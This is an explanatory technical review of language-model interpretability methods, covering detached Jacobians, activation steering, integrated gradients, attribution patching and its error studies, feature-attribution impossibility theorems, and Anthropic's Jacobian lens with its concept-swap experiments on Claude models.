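Passing this test shows that the software held the right terms fixed. It gives little information about what a model has learned, because the identity follows from the algebra, and a transformer of the same design with random weights would also pass.

Many other matrices would also reproduce the output. In the two-input network at (3, 1), the row (1, −1) gives 2, but so do (0, 2) and (0.6, 0.2). Golden's matrices are less arbitrary because they follow the operations that the model carried out, but those operations still leave a choice of what to fix. A SwiGLU layer multiplies Swish(Wx) by Zx, and Golden fixes the first factor. One could instead fix Zx, along with the sigmoid inside Swish, and let Wx vary. The output would be the same, but the matrices would generally be different. In the earlier product of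 2 and 3, fixing either number credits the whole output of 6 to the other.

Any evidence that the matrices are informative must therefore come from what they contain.

### Reading the matrices

One use is to measure how much each token contributed to an output. The terms Jᵢ⁺xᵢ are vectors that sum exactly to y. If any final normalisation is also held fixed, applying the unembedding matrix to each term would divide a word's score among the prompt's tokens. The same procedure works for the output of an intermediate layer, or of a single attention or MLP module.

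Golden focused on the singular vectors, some of which decode to readable words. In Qwen 3 14B, which completed the Marin prompt with "only", the output directions decoded to unintelligible tokens until around layer 25. The strongest directions there decoded to words including "largest", "most" and "bridge", and "only" became prominent in later layers.

Some of the weaker directions are harder to interpret. One list of decoded tokens from the final layers included "Kuwait", "Nile", "Edmonton", "Saskatchewan" and "Tulsa". Golden describes the places in the final layer as having notable bridges, but other labels could fit the same list. The decoding step also returns the best-matching tokens for any direction, even one with no meaning.

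A larger comparison ran 100 short phrases through Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 4B. Golden concluded that the strongest output direction in both models mainly corresponds to common words that could come next. For "To see", these included "the", "a", "an" and "what" in both models. He counted this shared pattern in 21 of the 100 phrases. For 38 phrases, Qwen's weaker directions included related words in other languages, mostly Chinese. For "The broken", these words meant "bicycle", "vase", "necklace" and "window".

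Golden interprets the Chinese words as evidence that Qwen shares representations of concepts across languages. That is plausible, but the directions could also reflect similarity between the output vectors of Chinese and English tokens. Testing the first explanation would require changing the concept inside the model and checking whether its predictions in both languages changed accordingly.

### How many dimensions the matrices use

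The matrices have very uneven gains. Golden measured this with the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared gains divided by the largest squared gain. It equals 1 when a matrix has only one channel. For the first token of the 100 phrases, it averaged 1.06 in Llama and 1.01 in Qwen. The stable rank of the map from the input to each layer's output also fell with depth. Fernando and Guitchounts similarly found that products of ordinary Jacobians narrow to a few directions.

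Golden infers that a few singular vectors can approximate the whole computation. The stable rank alone is not enough to support this because, like the effective rank, it gives little weight to weak channels. The weak channels can supply most of the output if the embedding is almost at right angles to the strongest input direction. A more direct test would remove them and check whether the model still predicts the same word.

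### Steering with a matrix

Golden also used detached Jacobians to change what models write. He ran a model on "The Golden Gate", which it continues with "Bridge", and computed the detached Jacobian from the input to an intermediate layer. He then multiplied this matrix by the embeddings of a different prompt and blended the result into that prompt's activation at the same layer:

new activation = λ · (original activation) + (1 − λ) · J⁺(steering phrase) · (new embeddings)

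The papers report three pilot examples. Qwen 3 8B continued "Here is a painting of the" with a description of the Golden Gate Bridge. Llama 3.1 8B's text about a trip to Arizona included a plan to hike the "Bright Golden Gate Bridge" in the Grand Canyon. Gemma 3 12B's text about New York included a fictional Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge".

Golden regards these results as validation that the detached Jacobian captures real semantic representations. They do show that the matrix carries information about the bridge, but there are only three examples, and there is a simpler possible explanation. If one channel dominates a matrix, multiplying the matrix by almost any embedding gives a vector along the same output direction, and only the size and sign change. Adding that vector to an activation would then work much like adding an ordinary steering vector. Comparing the method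 with an ordinary steering vector of the same strength would show whether the rest of the matrix contributes anything.

A detached Jacobian is exact only for the prompt on which it was computed, and steering applies it to a different one. The exactness of the reconstruction therefore cannot explain why the steering works, although Golden gives that explanation in an online comment about the method.

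### Small changes

The detached Jacobian can also wrongly predict the effect of a small change to a single prompt. If the RMSNorm input moves from (1, 7) to (1, 8), the true output moves from (0.2, 1.4) to about (0.175, 1.403). The ordinary Jacobian predicts (0.172, 1.404), which is close. The detached Jacobian predicts (0.2, 1.6), because it doesn't account for the divisor growing.

Treating the multiplier as fixed can even get the direction of an effect wrong. With β = 1, Swish turns an input of −2 into about −0.238, so the fixed multiplier is about 0.119. Raising the input to −1.9 lowers the output to about −0.247, but the fixed multiplier predicts a rise of about 0.012.

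For a small change δ in the input, the exact change in the output is

f(x + δ) − f(x) = J⁺(x)δ + [J⁺(x + δ) − J⁺(x)](x + δ)

The detached Jacobian at x gives only the first term. The second comes from changes in the gates, divisors and attention weights. Making δ smaller doesn't make the second term negligible relative to the first, because in general both shrink at the same rate. In a ReLU network without biases, the second term is zero until δ is large enough to switch a neuron on or off.

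Golden acknowledges that the matrices are accurate only at the input where they were computed and change greatly a short distance away. He argues that this matters less for language models, because their inputs are separate tokens and there is no obvious reason to study embeddings that correspond to no word. This defence is reasonable if the aim is to account for the output on a given prompt. It doesn't help researchers who steer or ablate activations, because the altered activations can take values that no token produces. It also doesn't help to determine how a different word would have changed the answer, since replacing a token can change every matrix in the sum.

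### What the fixed terms leave unexplained

The detached Jacobian holds attention weights fixed, so it omits how the model computed them. Suppose an attention head assigns weights of 0.9 and 0.1 to two tokens whose values are 5 and 9. Its output is 5.4, and the detached Jacobian correctly attributes 4.5 to the first token and 0.9 to the second, but it doesn't show why the weights were 0.9 and 0.1. If another word in the prompt had reversed the weights, the output would have been 8.6.

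If a word affects the answer only by changing the attention weights, its own term in the sum contributes nothing to the answer. For example, in a question about two people, the word "younger" might determine which person's name the model copies. Replacing it with "older" would then change the answer, but the contribution appears in the term for the copied name.

This limitation is central to an exchange about the Jacobian lens, a method that averages Jacobians over many texts to read activations as words. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic asked an outside reviewer to write, distinguishes finding a model's variables (the quantities it represents) from finding its algorithms (the circuits that compute those quantities). The reviewer firmly classes the Jacobian lens as a method for finding variables and does not expect it to reveal much about how a model computes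 them.

Golden replied that, for certain nonlinear networks, the Jacobian can capture "exactly how the variable or representation is being computed" for a particular input. He cited the work on image denoisers and his own detached Jacobians, which cover the whole path from the embeddings to an output or an intermediate activation.

The reply is correct in a limited sense. For one prompt, the detached Jacobian records how signals passed through the gates and attention weights that the model used, and it can do this layer by layer. A list of the variables in an activation does not record this. But an algorithm must also specify what happens when the input changes. In the two-input network, the Jacobian at (3, 1) gives the subtraction, x₁ − x₂, but not the comparison that determined which number to subtract. The network makes that comparison through its ReLU slopes, which the Jacobian calculation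 holds fixed.

Golden suggests computing detached Jacobians for many predictions and looking for patterns among them. This could reveal that a model uses similar matrices for similar prompts, but it wouldn't explain what makes the model switch from one matrix to another. In a transformer, explaining that requires tracing each attention weight back to the query and keys that produced it. Those vectors depend on the gates and attention weights of earlier layers, and holding these fixed as well would leave their values unexplained. Attribution graphs, which map how features affect one another on a single prompt, have a similar problem when they hold attention weights fixed.

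## When does a derivative predict the effect of a real change?

A Jacobian can badly predict the effects of large changes, and people usually ask about large changes, such as swapping one word for another or removing a concept from an activation. Suppose x₂ rises from 1 to 5 in the two-input network at (3, 1). The Jacobian is (1, −1), so it predicts that the output will fall by 4, from 2 to −2. The true output is |3 − 5| = 2, the same as before.

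The prediction is exact until x₂ reaches 3. At that point the output is zero, the active neuron switches off, the other one switches on, and the output starts to rise. How far one can trust a derivative depends on where the network's slope changes, and one can't find that point from the derivative alone.

### Adding up derivatives along a path

One remedy is to take derivatives all the way from the starting point to the end point. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, developed this idea into a method called integrated gradients. Let F be a function with a single output, x′ the starting point (the baseline) and x the end point. As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from one to the other. By the chain rule, the output changes along the way at the rate Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂F/∂xᵢ. Integrating this rate gives the total change:

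F(x) − F(x′) = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Each term in the sum is the integrated gradient of one input, which is the distance the input moved times its average derivative along the line. The terms always add up to the true change in the output, which is what completeness means for a method with a baseline.

In the move from (3, 1) to (3, 5), x₁ does not change, so its score is zero. The derivative with respect to x₂ is −1 as x₂ goes from 1 to 3 and +1 as it goes from 3 to 5, so the score for x₂ is −2 + 2 = 0, which equals the true change in the output.

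Software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually came within 5 per cent of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. When only one input changes, running the network twice, once before the change and once after, gives the answer faster. The method is more useful when several inputs change together and someone wants to divide the total change in output among them.

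### The choice of baseline and path

That division depends on the baseline. The network's output is zero at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (3, 3), so each is a reasonable baseline for explaining its output of 2 at (3, 1). The division also depends on the path from the baseline, which could be a straight line or could change one input at a time.

| Baseline | Path to (3, 1) | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
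| (0, 0) | Straight line | 3 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | Straight line | 2 | 0 |
| (3, 3) | Straight line | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 0) | x₁ first, then x₂ | 3 | −1 |
| (0, 0) | x₂ first, then x₁ | 1 | 1 |

Every row adds up to 2. The first row matches the split from multiplying the Jacobian by the input. The match holds for any ReLU network without biases, because the Jacobian stays the same along a straight line from zero to the input.

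Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and for which the network's output is near zero, such as a black image or, for text, an embedding of all zeros. No token has an all-zero embedding, and most points between it and a real embedding match no token either. The scores therefore depend partly on how the network behaves on inputs it never receives.

The argument for the straight line is symmetry, since it is the only path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with identical roles and values. Another option, and the idea behind the widely used attribution method SHAP, is to average over every order in which the inputs could change. For the (0, 0) baseline, this gives scores of 2 and 0. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two approaches on the function min(x₁, x₂), moving from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign the whole change to x₁, while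 averaging over orders assigns half to each input. They concede that preferring one answer over the other is "somewhat subjective".

### Estimating a patch from one gradient

Activation patching measures the effect of a large change directly, but it needs a separate run of the model for each component. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations to test in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind language model, on a 1,024-token prompt. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all these effects at once.

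Let M be the score of interest, such as the log-probability of the right answer. Let a be a component's activation on the original prompt, and let a + δ be its activation on the other prompt. Then

activation patching: Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

attribution patching: Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ

Here ∇M(a) is the gradient, the Jacobian of a function with one output. A forward pass on each of the two prompts gives δ for every component, and one backward pass gives every gradient, so the calculation takes three passes instead of billions.

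The same approach works for connections, or edges, between components. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, defines an edge's score as the change in one component's output times the gradient at the next component's input. GPT-2 Small has about 10,000 edges, according to *Beyond Patching* (2026), and testing each one exactly takes one forward pass. Attribution graphs also rely on such linear estimates.

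A derivative-based estimate has to assume the same replacement value as the experiment it predicts. *FlyHack* (2026) tested this in a model of the fruit fly's visual system. When the experiment replaced a connection with an average value, estimates that assumed the connection was set to zero predicted the effect poorly, with an agreement score of 0.190. Estimates that assumed the average value scored 0.884.

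Even with a matching replacement, the estimates can be poor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that the estimated and measured effects of edges were only weakly related, with an R² of 0.27. On average, the estimates were about twice the measured effects. For one edge with an unusually large estimate, the effect grew more and more slowly as the replacement proceeded, so a linear estimate from the starting point was too high.

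### Important components that the estimate misses

Kramár and colleagues worry more about estimates that are too low than about estimates that are too high. A researcher can patch the top-ranked components one by one and discard any that don't matter, but a component with a very low estimate never gets patched. They identified two causes of such misses.

A derivative can greatly underestimate the effect of a change when attention is saturated. Suppose an attention head splits its attention between two tokens, and the first token's score is 6 higher, which gives it a weight of 0.998. The softmax function is almost flat there, with a slope of about 0.0025. If a patch lowers the first token's score by 8, its weight falls by 0.88, to 0.12, but the derivative predicts a fall of only 0.02.

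The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the answer's score by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the linear approximation overstates the reduction by 11 per cent, the estimated total is 0.001, a hundredth of the true value.

Their improved method, AtP\*, addresses each problem. When patching a query or a key, it calculates the new attention weights exactly and applies the linear approximation only to the rest of the network. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes. To deal with cancellation, it runs one extra backward pass per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In the example, blocking the layer that carries the −0.90 leaves an estimate of about 1.00.

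Kramár and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Ordinary attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than every alternative they tried, and AtP\* improved on it further. In one Pythia-12B test, most of the gain on attention components came from computing the attention weights exactly.

The evidence for the cancellation explanation is mixed. For the three neurons that the second remedy helped most, the direct effect was 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons that had a direct effect. The first two ratios fit the explanation, but the third neuron had no direct effect to cancel, so its low estimate must have had another cause, possibly two indirect routes that offset each other.

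These tests covered only a handful of prompt sets and measured how well each method ranked components, not whether the estimated effects were the right size.

### Comparisons on newer models

Later studies measured the size of the errors. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared estimates with exact patching on 14 combinations of model and task, using models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, attribution patching's average error was between 7 and 69 per cent of the range of the true effects.

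They trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the patch, rather than to the nonlinear function at the patched component. The largest term the linear estimate omits is ½δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M. This curvature was 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature of the component's activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the component's own curvature produced errors above 750 per cent.

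Software can calculate the omitted term with one extra backward pass, without building the whole Hessian. It can also split the patch into several steps and correct each one. The table gives the errors, in per cent, for some of the tests. In the names task, a model must complete a sentence such as "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to" with "Jessica". The last column uses integrated gradients with 10 points, calculated separately for each component.

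| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Not run |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | Not run |
| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | Not run |

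The corrections work well on names in most models but do little for factual recall. A single correction can also overshoot, as it did for Pythia-410M. In the two-input network, a single correction leaves the estimate at −4 because the second derivatives are zero at (3, 1). Five equal steps give −0.8, because some of them start beyond the bend.

The factual results are hard to explain by curvature alone. With enough points, integrated gradients along a component's patch should equal the measured effect, but with 10 points the error in Pythia-410M is still 63.9 per cent. Either 10 points are far too few, or the estimate and the measurement differ in some other way.

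*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small models, recommends integrated gradients as the default for any fully trained network. It argues that training brings the loss close to a minimum, where the linear term is small and the higher-order terms dominate. The argument is weaker for individual prompts, because training reduces the average loss but doesn't necessarily flatten the response to every activation. The method also takes a lot of compute, which Zhang and Wang put at about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion parameters or more.

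A variant that uses less compute averages gradients along a path between the two whole prompts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes it as a remedy for gradients that are close to zero on the original prompt. But the variant changes every component at once, so a component's score may no longer equal the effect of patching that component alone.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested whether layer normalisation explains the error in attribution patching, and found the method about as inaccurate in a version of GPT-2 Small without layer normalisation. *RelP* (2025) replaced ordinary gradients with coefficients from different backpropagation rules. In GPT-2 Large and Pythia-410M, its estimates were closer than those of attribution patching to the results of exact patching in the residual stream and the first MLP layer, where attribution patching did worst.

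*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes a problem caused by the way softmax redistributes attention. When one token loses weight, the others gain it, and the gradient can vanish even for a token that matters. The paper's modified gradients were good at finding sets of components that work together. But on 12 of 13 tasks, Zhang and Wang found them significantly less accurate than plain attribution patching at estimating the effects of single components.

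Estimated effects can be far off in size and still give a useful shortlist. On the names task in GPT-2, attribution patching found 95 per cent of the 20 most important attention heads. It underestimated the effect of one head, which detects repeated names, by a factor of 4.4, and ranked it 27th when its true rank was seventh. The correction moved the head up to 12th.

Measuring a few effects exactly can also improve the remaining estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that errors on a single prompt tend to have the same sign. They measured a small sample of components and shifted all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error. On Gemma 2 9B, the average error was 17 to 26 per cent lower than when they used the same computing time to check the largest estimates. The method also improved the estimates on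 Qwen3-32B. Two of the three researchers also wrote the earlier comparison, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

Outside language models, the estimates can fail altogether. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between attribution patching's estimates and the effects measured by activation patching (r = 0.089) in π0.5, a model that controls robots from images and instructions. For changes to direction words, attribution patching predicted a large positive effect, but the measured effect was negative.

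### What an attribution score cannot reveal

Integrated gradients give the correct total for the move from baseline to input, but people often use the scores for other questions, such as whether raising an input slightly would raise the output. For the move from (3, 1) to (3, 5), x₂ scores zero, even though raising x₂ by 0.1 from (3, 5) raises the output by 0.1.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that this problem affects every method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score depends only on its own function.

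Two functions of one input show why the problem arises:

A(x) = ReLU(x − 2)

B(x) = min(2x, 6 − x)

A and B both equal 0 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 4, so with a baseline of 0, any complete method must give x a score of 2 for each. But around x = 4, A rises and B falls. The argument extends to models with many inputs because such a model may depend on only one of them, and linearity then reduces its score to the one-input case.

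The theorem has two assumptions. The input must be able to vary over some interval around the example, with at least part of the baseline outside that interval. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with straight-line pieces elsewhere, which ReLU networks of moderate size can do. Under these assumptions, any test that uses only the attribution score satisfies

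specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the minimum probability that the test detects a behaviour that is present, and specificity is the minimum probability that it rules out a behaviour that is absent. A test with a sensitivity of 0.8 has a specificity of at most 0.2. Guessing "present" 80 per cent of the time, without looking at the model, would do as well.

This is a worst-case result about a class of models, so scores could still be informative for the networks that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular and three image datasets, with 10 trained networks for each. They tested whether the scores could predict if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no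 method clearly beat guessing on images.

The theorem applies when someone uses an integrated gradients score from one patch to predict the effect of a different change. Integrated gradients can still measure the effect of the original patch, because completeness guarantees the right answer in that case. The theorem doesn't cover attribution patching, whose estimates need not add up to the true change.

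Some newer methods avoid the theorem by giving up one or both properties. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) keeps linearity but drops completeness, and *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which learns scores for a language model's components, has neither. A method that avoids the theorem can still make inaccurate predictions.

Bilodeau and colleagues also find that the gradient is reliable for small enough changes, and that every method they study is reliable if the model is linear. For larger changes, one can run the model on many altered inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a model is sensitive to a 5 per cent change in any of 10 inputs, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90 per cent. This assumes a known limit on how steeply the output can change.

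## How does the Jacobian lens compress many Jacobians into a list of words?

Most of the Jacobians discussed so far describe a model's response on a single prompt. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, averages Jacobians over a thousand texts and combines the average with the unembedding matrix. This gives each vocabulary token one direction per layer. Comparing an activation with those directions produces a ranked list of words. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and tested it mainly on the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

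### Earlier lenses

The simplest way to read an activation as words is the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to an activation from an earlier layer, as Lincroft and colleagues did at "Tower". It assumes that every layer uses the same direction for each word as the last layer does. This is reasonable near the end of a network, where few blocks remain to change the residual stream, but less accurate in earlier layers.

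The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer. Before applying the unembedding matrix, it multiplies the activation by another matrix and adds a constant vector (an affine map). Training adjusts this matrix and vector to bring the resulting word probabilities as close as possible to the model's final prediction.

Hernandez and colleagues used Jacobians instead of a trained predictor. For each relation, they took the Jacobian from a model's representation of the subject to its representation of the related object, and averaged it over a handful of examples. The resulting map for "plays instrument" takes "Miles Davis" to "trumpet". Each relation has its own map, whereas the J-lens uses one map per layer for everything the model might write.

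### One matrix per layer

For each layer ℓ, the J-lens averages the Jacobians from the residual stream at that layer to the residual stream at the end of the network:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t)]

Here h is the residual-stream vector, t is the position where the small change occurs, and t′ is the position where its effect appears. E averages over many texts and all pairs of positions where t′ ≥ t. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text resembling a model's pretraining data. Each sequence has 8,256 pairs of positions, so each J_ℓ averages about 8.3 million Jacobians. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, averaging would replace the 139 billion entries for a single text with 16.8 million for all the texts together.

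Software can compute J_ℓ without computing each of those 8.3 million matrices separately. It runs the model on a sequence, picks one coordinate of the final residual stream, and adds up that coordinate's values across all positions. A single backward pass then gives the derivative of this sum with respect to the stream at every layer and position. Because earlier positions never depend on later ones, the derivative at position t includes only effects on t and later positions. Averaging over t gives one row of J_ℓ for every layer. A stream with 4,096 coordinates therefore needs 4,096 backward passes per sequence, which software can run in batches.

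This procedure sums over target positions instead of averaging over them, which makes the matrix 64.5 times larger for a 128-token sequence. Normalisation removes this extra factor, so it doesn't affect the readout. The procedure also weights every pair of positions equally, so the first token is the source in 128 pairs and the last token in only one. Excluding the first few tokens made no meaningful difference to Gurnee and colleagues' results.

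Other choices mattered slightly more. For Sonnet 4.5, the default lens stops at the penultimate layer because including the last block sometimes added noise to the word lists. Holding attention patterns fixed, as Golden does in detached Jacobians, could increase the causal effect of the resulting directions. With only 10 sequences, the J-lens outperformed the two earlier lenses on the paper's tests, and more sequences improved it modestly.

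### From a matrix to a ranked list

To read an activation h at layer ℓ, the J-lens skips all the remaining layers and uses J_ℓ in their place:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

W_U is the unembedding matrix and "norm" is the model's final normalisation. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a J-lens vector, a direction in the residual stream at layer ℓ that corresponds to a single token. Apart from a normalising factor, a token's score is the inner product of its vector with the activation. A token therefore ranks high when the activation points in a direction that, averaged over many contexts, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later.

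*J-Space* (2026), an independent explanation of the method, compares the logit lens and the J-lens on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, the early lists contain possible next words such as "been" and "not", and "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "Spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24. Words for body parts, such as "legs" and "claws", then replace it.

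Including later positions in the average is important because a model often retrieves information before using it. Neel Nanda, who proposed attribution patching, gives an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of reviews that Anthropic invited. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan", where it is unlikely to be the next word but could easily appear later. Nanda notes that versions of the J-lens that measure only the effect on the current position were just slightly better than the logit lens in the reviewed paper's tests.

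### J-space

There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions in the residual stream, so any activation usually equals many different weighted sums of them. A reader would learn very little from a sum of thousands of word vectors, so Gurnee and colleagues define J-space as the set of activations that equal a sum of at most k J-lens vectors with non-negative weights, where k is usually 25 or less.

Each choice of k vectors defines a cone, and J-space is the union of these cones. Despite its name, it isn't a subspace, because adding two activations that each need 25 vectors may give one that needs 50, which lies outside the set. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in the set, and the remainder is the activation minus that point.

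An algorithm called gradient pursuit approximates the component by choosing vectors and adjusting their weights to rebuild as much of the activation as possible. The result is usually less repetitive than the top of the ranked list, because once the vector for "spider" has been included, adding the one for "spiders" may improve the reconstruction very little.

To estimate how many vectors are active at once, Gurnee and colleagues kept adding vectors until the next one improved the reconstruction less than a control set of random directions did. The median number of active vectors was close to zero in the first third of the network and about 25 in the middle layers. That many vectors explained at most 10 per cent of the variance in activations beyond what random directions explained. Most of the variation lies outside J-space, including in features for syntax and other routine processing.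 *J-Space* points out that the 10 per cent figure doesn't measure J-space's share of the model's dimensions or information.

Twenty-five active vectors may represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of 80 unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read appeared in the top 25 across all the middle layers, and only one or two appeared at a single layer. When the words all came from one category, nearly the whole list appeared after the first few items, including words the model had not yet reached. If "whale" appears in the top 25 after the model has read "shark", it is therefore best read as a sign of the category rather than of a whale. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who commented on the paper, also suggest that redundancy inflates the figure of 25.

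### Swapping two concepts

A word in a readout may play no part in producing the answer, so Gurnee and colleagues also changed activations and then continued running the model. In their main experiment, they swapped two concepts and left the rest of the activation unchanged.

Let v_s and v_t be the J-lens vectors for the source and target words, and let V be the matrix with these two vectors as its columns. The method reads the activation's coordinates along the two vectors, c = V†h, where V† is the pseudoinverse of V. It then swaps the two coordinates and writes them back:

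h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here σ exchanges the two entries of c. Suppose v_s = (1, 0, 0), v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (3.6, 0.8, 5). The coordinates are 3 and 1, since 3v_s + v_t = (3.6, 0.8, 0). Swapping them gives v_s + 3v_t = (2.8, 2.4, 0), so the new activation is (2.8, 2.4, 5). The third number stays the same because v_s and v_t are both 0 there.

The pseudoinverse is needed because J-lens vectors can overlap. The inner products of h with the source and target vectors are 3.6 and 2.8, so the target seems almost as strong as the source. Most of the 2.8 comes from the overlap, and the pseudoinverse removes that part.

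In one experiment, researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the readout just before the answer, and the model wrote "Soccer". When researchers swapped the vector for "Soccer" with the vector for "Rugby", the model wrote "Rugby" instead.

### A small component with large effects

Another direction related to rugby might have worked equally well, so this result alone doesn't show that J-space has a special role. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built concept vectors without using the lens. For each concept, they recorded the activation just before the model responded to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They then used 16 J-lens vectors to split each concept vector into a J-space component and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the concept vector's variance.

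They applied the same approach to two-hop questions, where a model has to work out an unstated fact before answering. For each unstated fact, they averaged activations over different prompts that implied it, subtracted the average over all the facts, and split the result using 25 J-lens vectors. The J-space component typically explained 10 to 15 per cent of the variance.

| What the swap exchanged | Naming an item: target among the top five outputs | Two-hop question: target answer ranked first |
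|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the relevant J-space coordinates held at their original values | 0% | 6% |

The last row suggests that the remainder's small effect depends largely on later layers writing the concept back into J-space, because the effect almost disappeared when the researchers blocked this.

In the naming experiment, Gurnee and colleagues rescaled every change to the same size. At its natural size, a component with 6.5 per cent of the variance is only about a quarter as long as the remainder, so rescaling enlarges it almost fourfold relative to the remainder. The experiment shows that a step in a J-space direction affects the answer more than an equally long step elsewhere, but it doesn't measure how much each part contributes in an ordinary run. An effect on the model's next word is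 also partly built into the method, because the lens consists of average effects on output words. The two-hop result is more informative because the model doesn't write the intermediate concept.

The model's weights may help explain why such a small component has large effects. In the middle layers, MLP blocks amplified J-lens vectors by up to about 10 times as much as random directions, but did not especially amplify the output directions of individual neurons. Gurnee and colleagues sent each direction through a block on its own, and they acknowledge that the rest of an activation could change the result. They also disabled the 1 per cent of attention heads in the middle layers that were best at copying J-lens vectors between tokens. At the most affected layers, 67 per cent of the top 25 words remained, compared with 86 per cent after disabling random heads. The model's top prediction changed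 at only 5 per cent of positions, against 2 per cent for the random heads.

### Steps that the model doesn't write down

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appears in Sonnet 4.5's middle layers. Swapping it for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Similar swaps on 50 two-hop questions put the expected new answer first in 54 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

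In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17 per cent of the network's depth. Nanda finds this convincing evidence that the model takes two steps. Under two other explanations, both swaps should work at similar depths. One is that the vector for "spider" overlaps with the vector for "8", so swapping in "ant" might simply add some "6". Nanda describes a related possibility for the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The word "champagne" might activate a general French direction, which combines with a "capital city" direction to give Paris without a separate step through France.

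For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the top entry in the Opus 4.5 readout follows the order of the arithmetic steps. It is 21 about 71 per cent of the way through the network, 42 about 8 per cent later, and 49 in the last few layers. In activation patching experiments, each number mattered at the same depths where it topped the readout.

The lens also picks up planned words. Sonnet 4.5 followed "The soldier marched into the night" with a line ending in "the coming fight", and "fight" appeared in the readout before the model began the line. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, so the planned ending had influenced how the model led up to it.

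The model can also use one vector to answer several types of question. Swapping "France" for "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), argues that if the model stored a separate copy of the country for each type of question, the swap would have affected at most one answer. In a larger test of 16 question types about countries, months, animals and number words, the expected answer came first in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double the swap strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. They tended to fail when the original concept's vector was weakly active, so the model may represent some of these concepts in directions that the lens doesn't find.

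### Tasks that don't depend on J-space

A word can appear in the readout without affecting the answer. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages and swapped the name of each passage's language, such as Spanish for French. The model then named the wrong language on almost every trial. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text. "Spanish" appeared in the readouts at similar rates in all these tasks.

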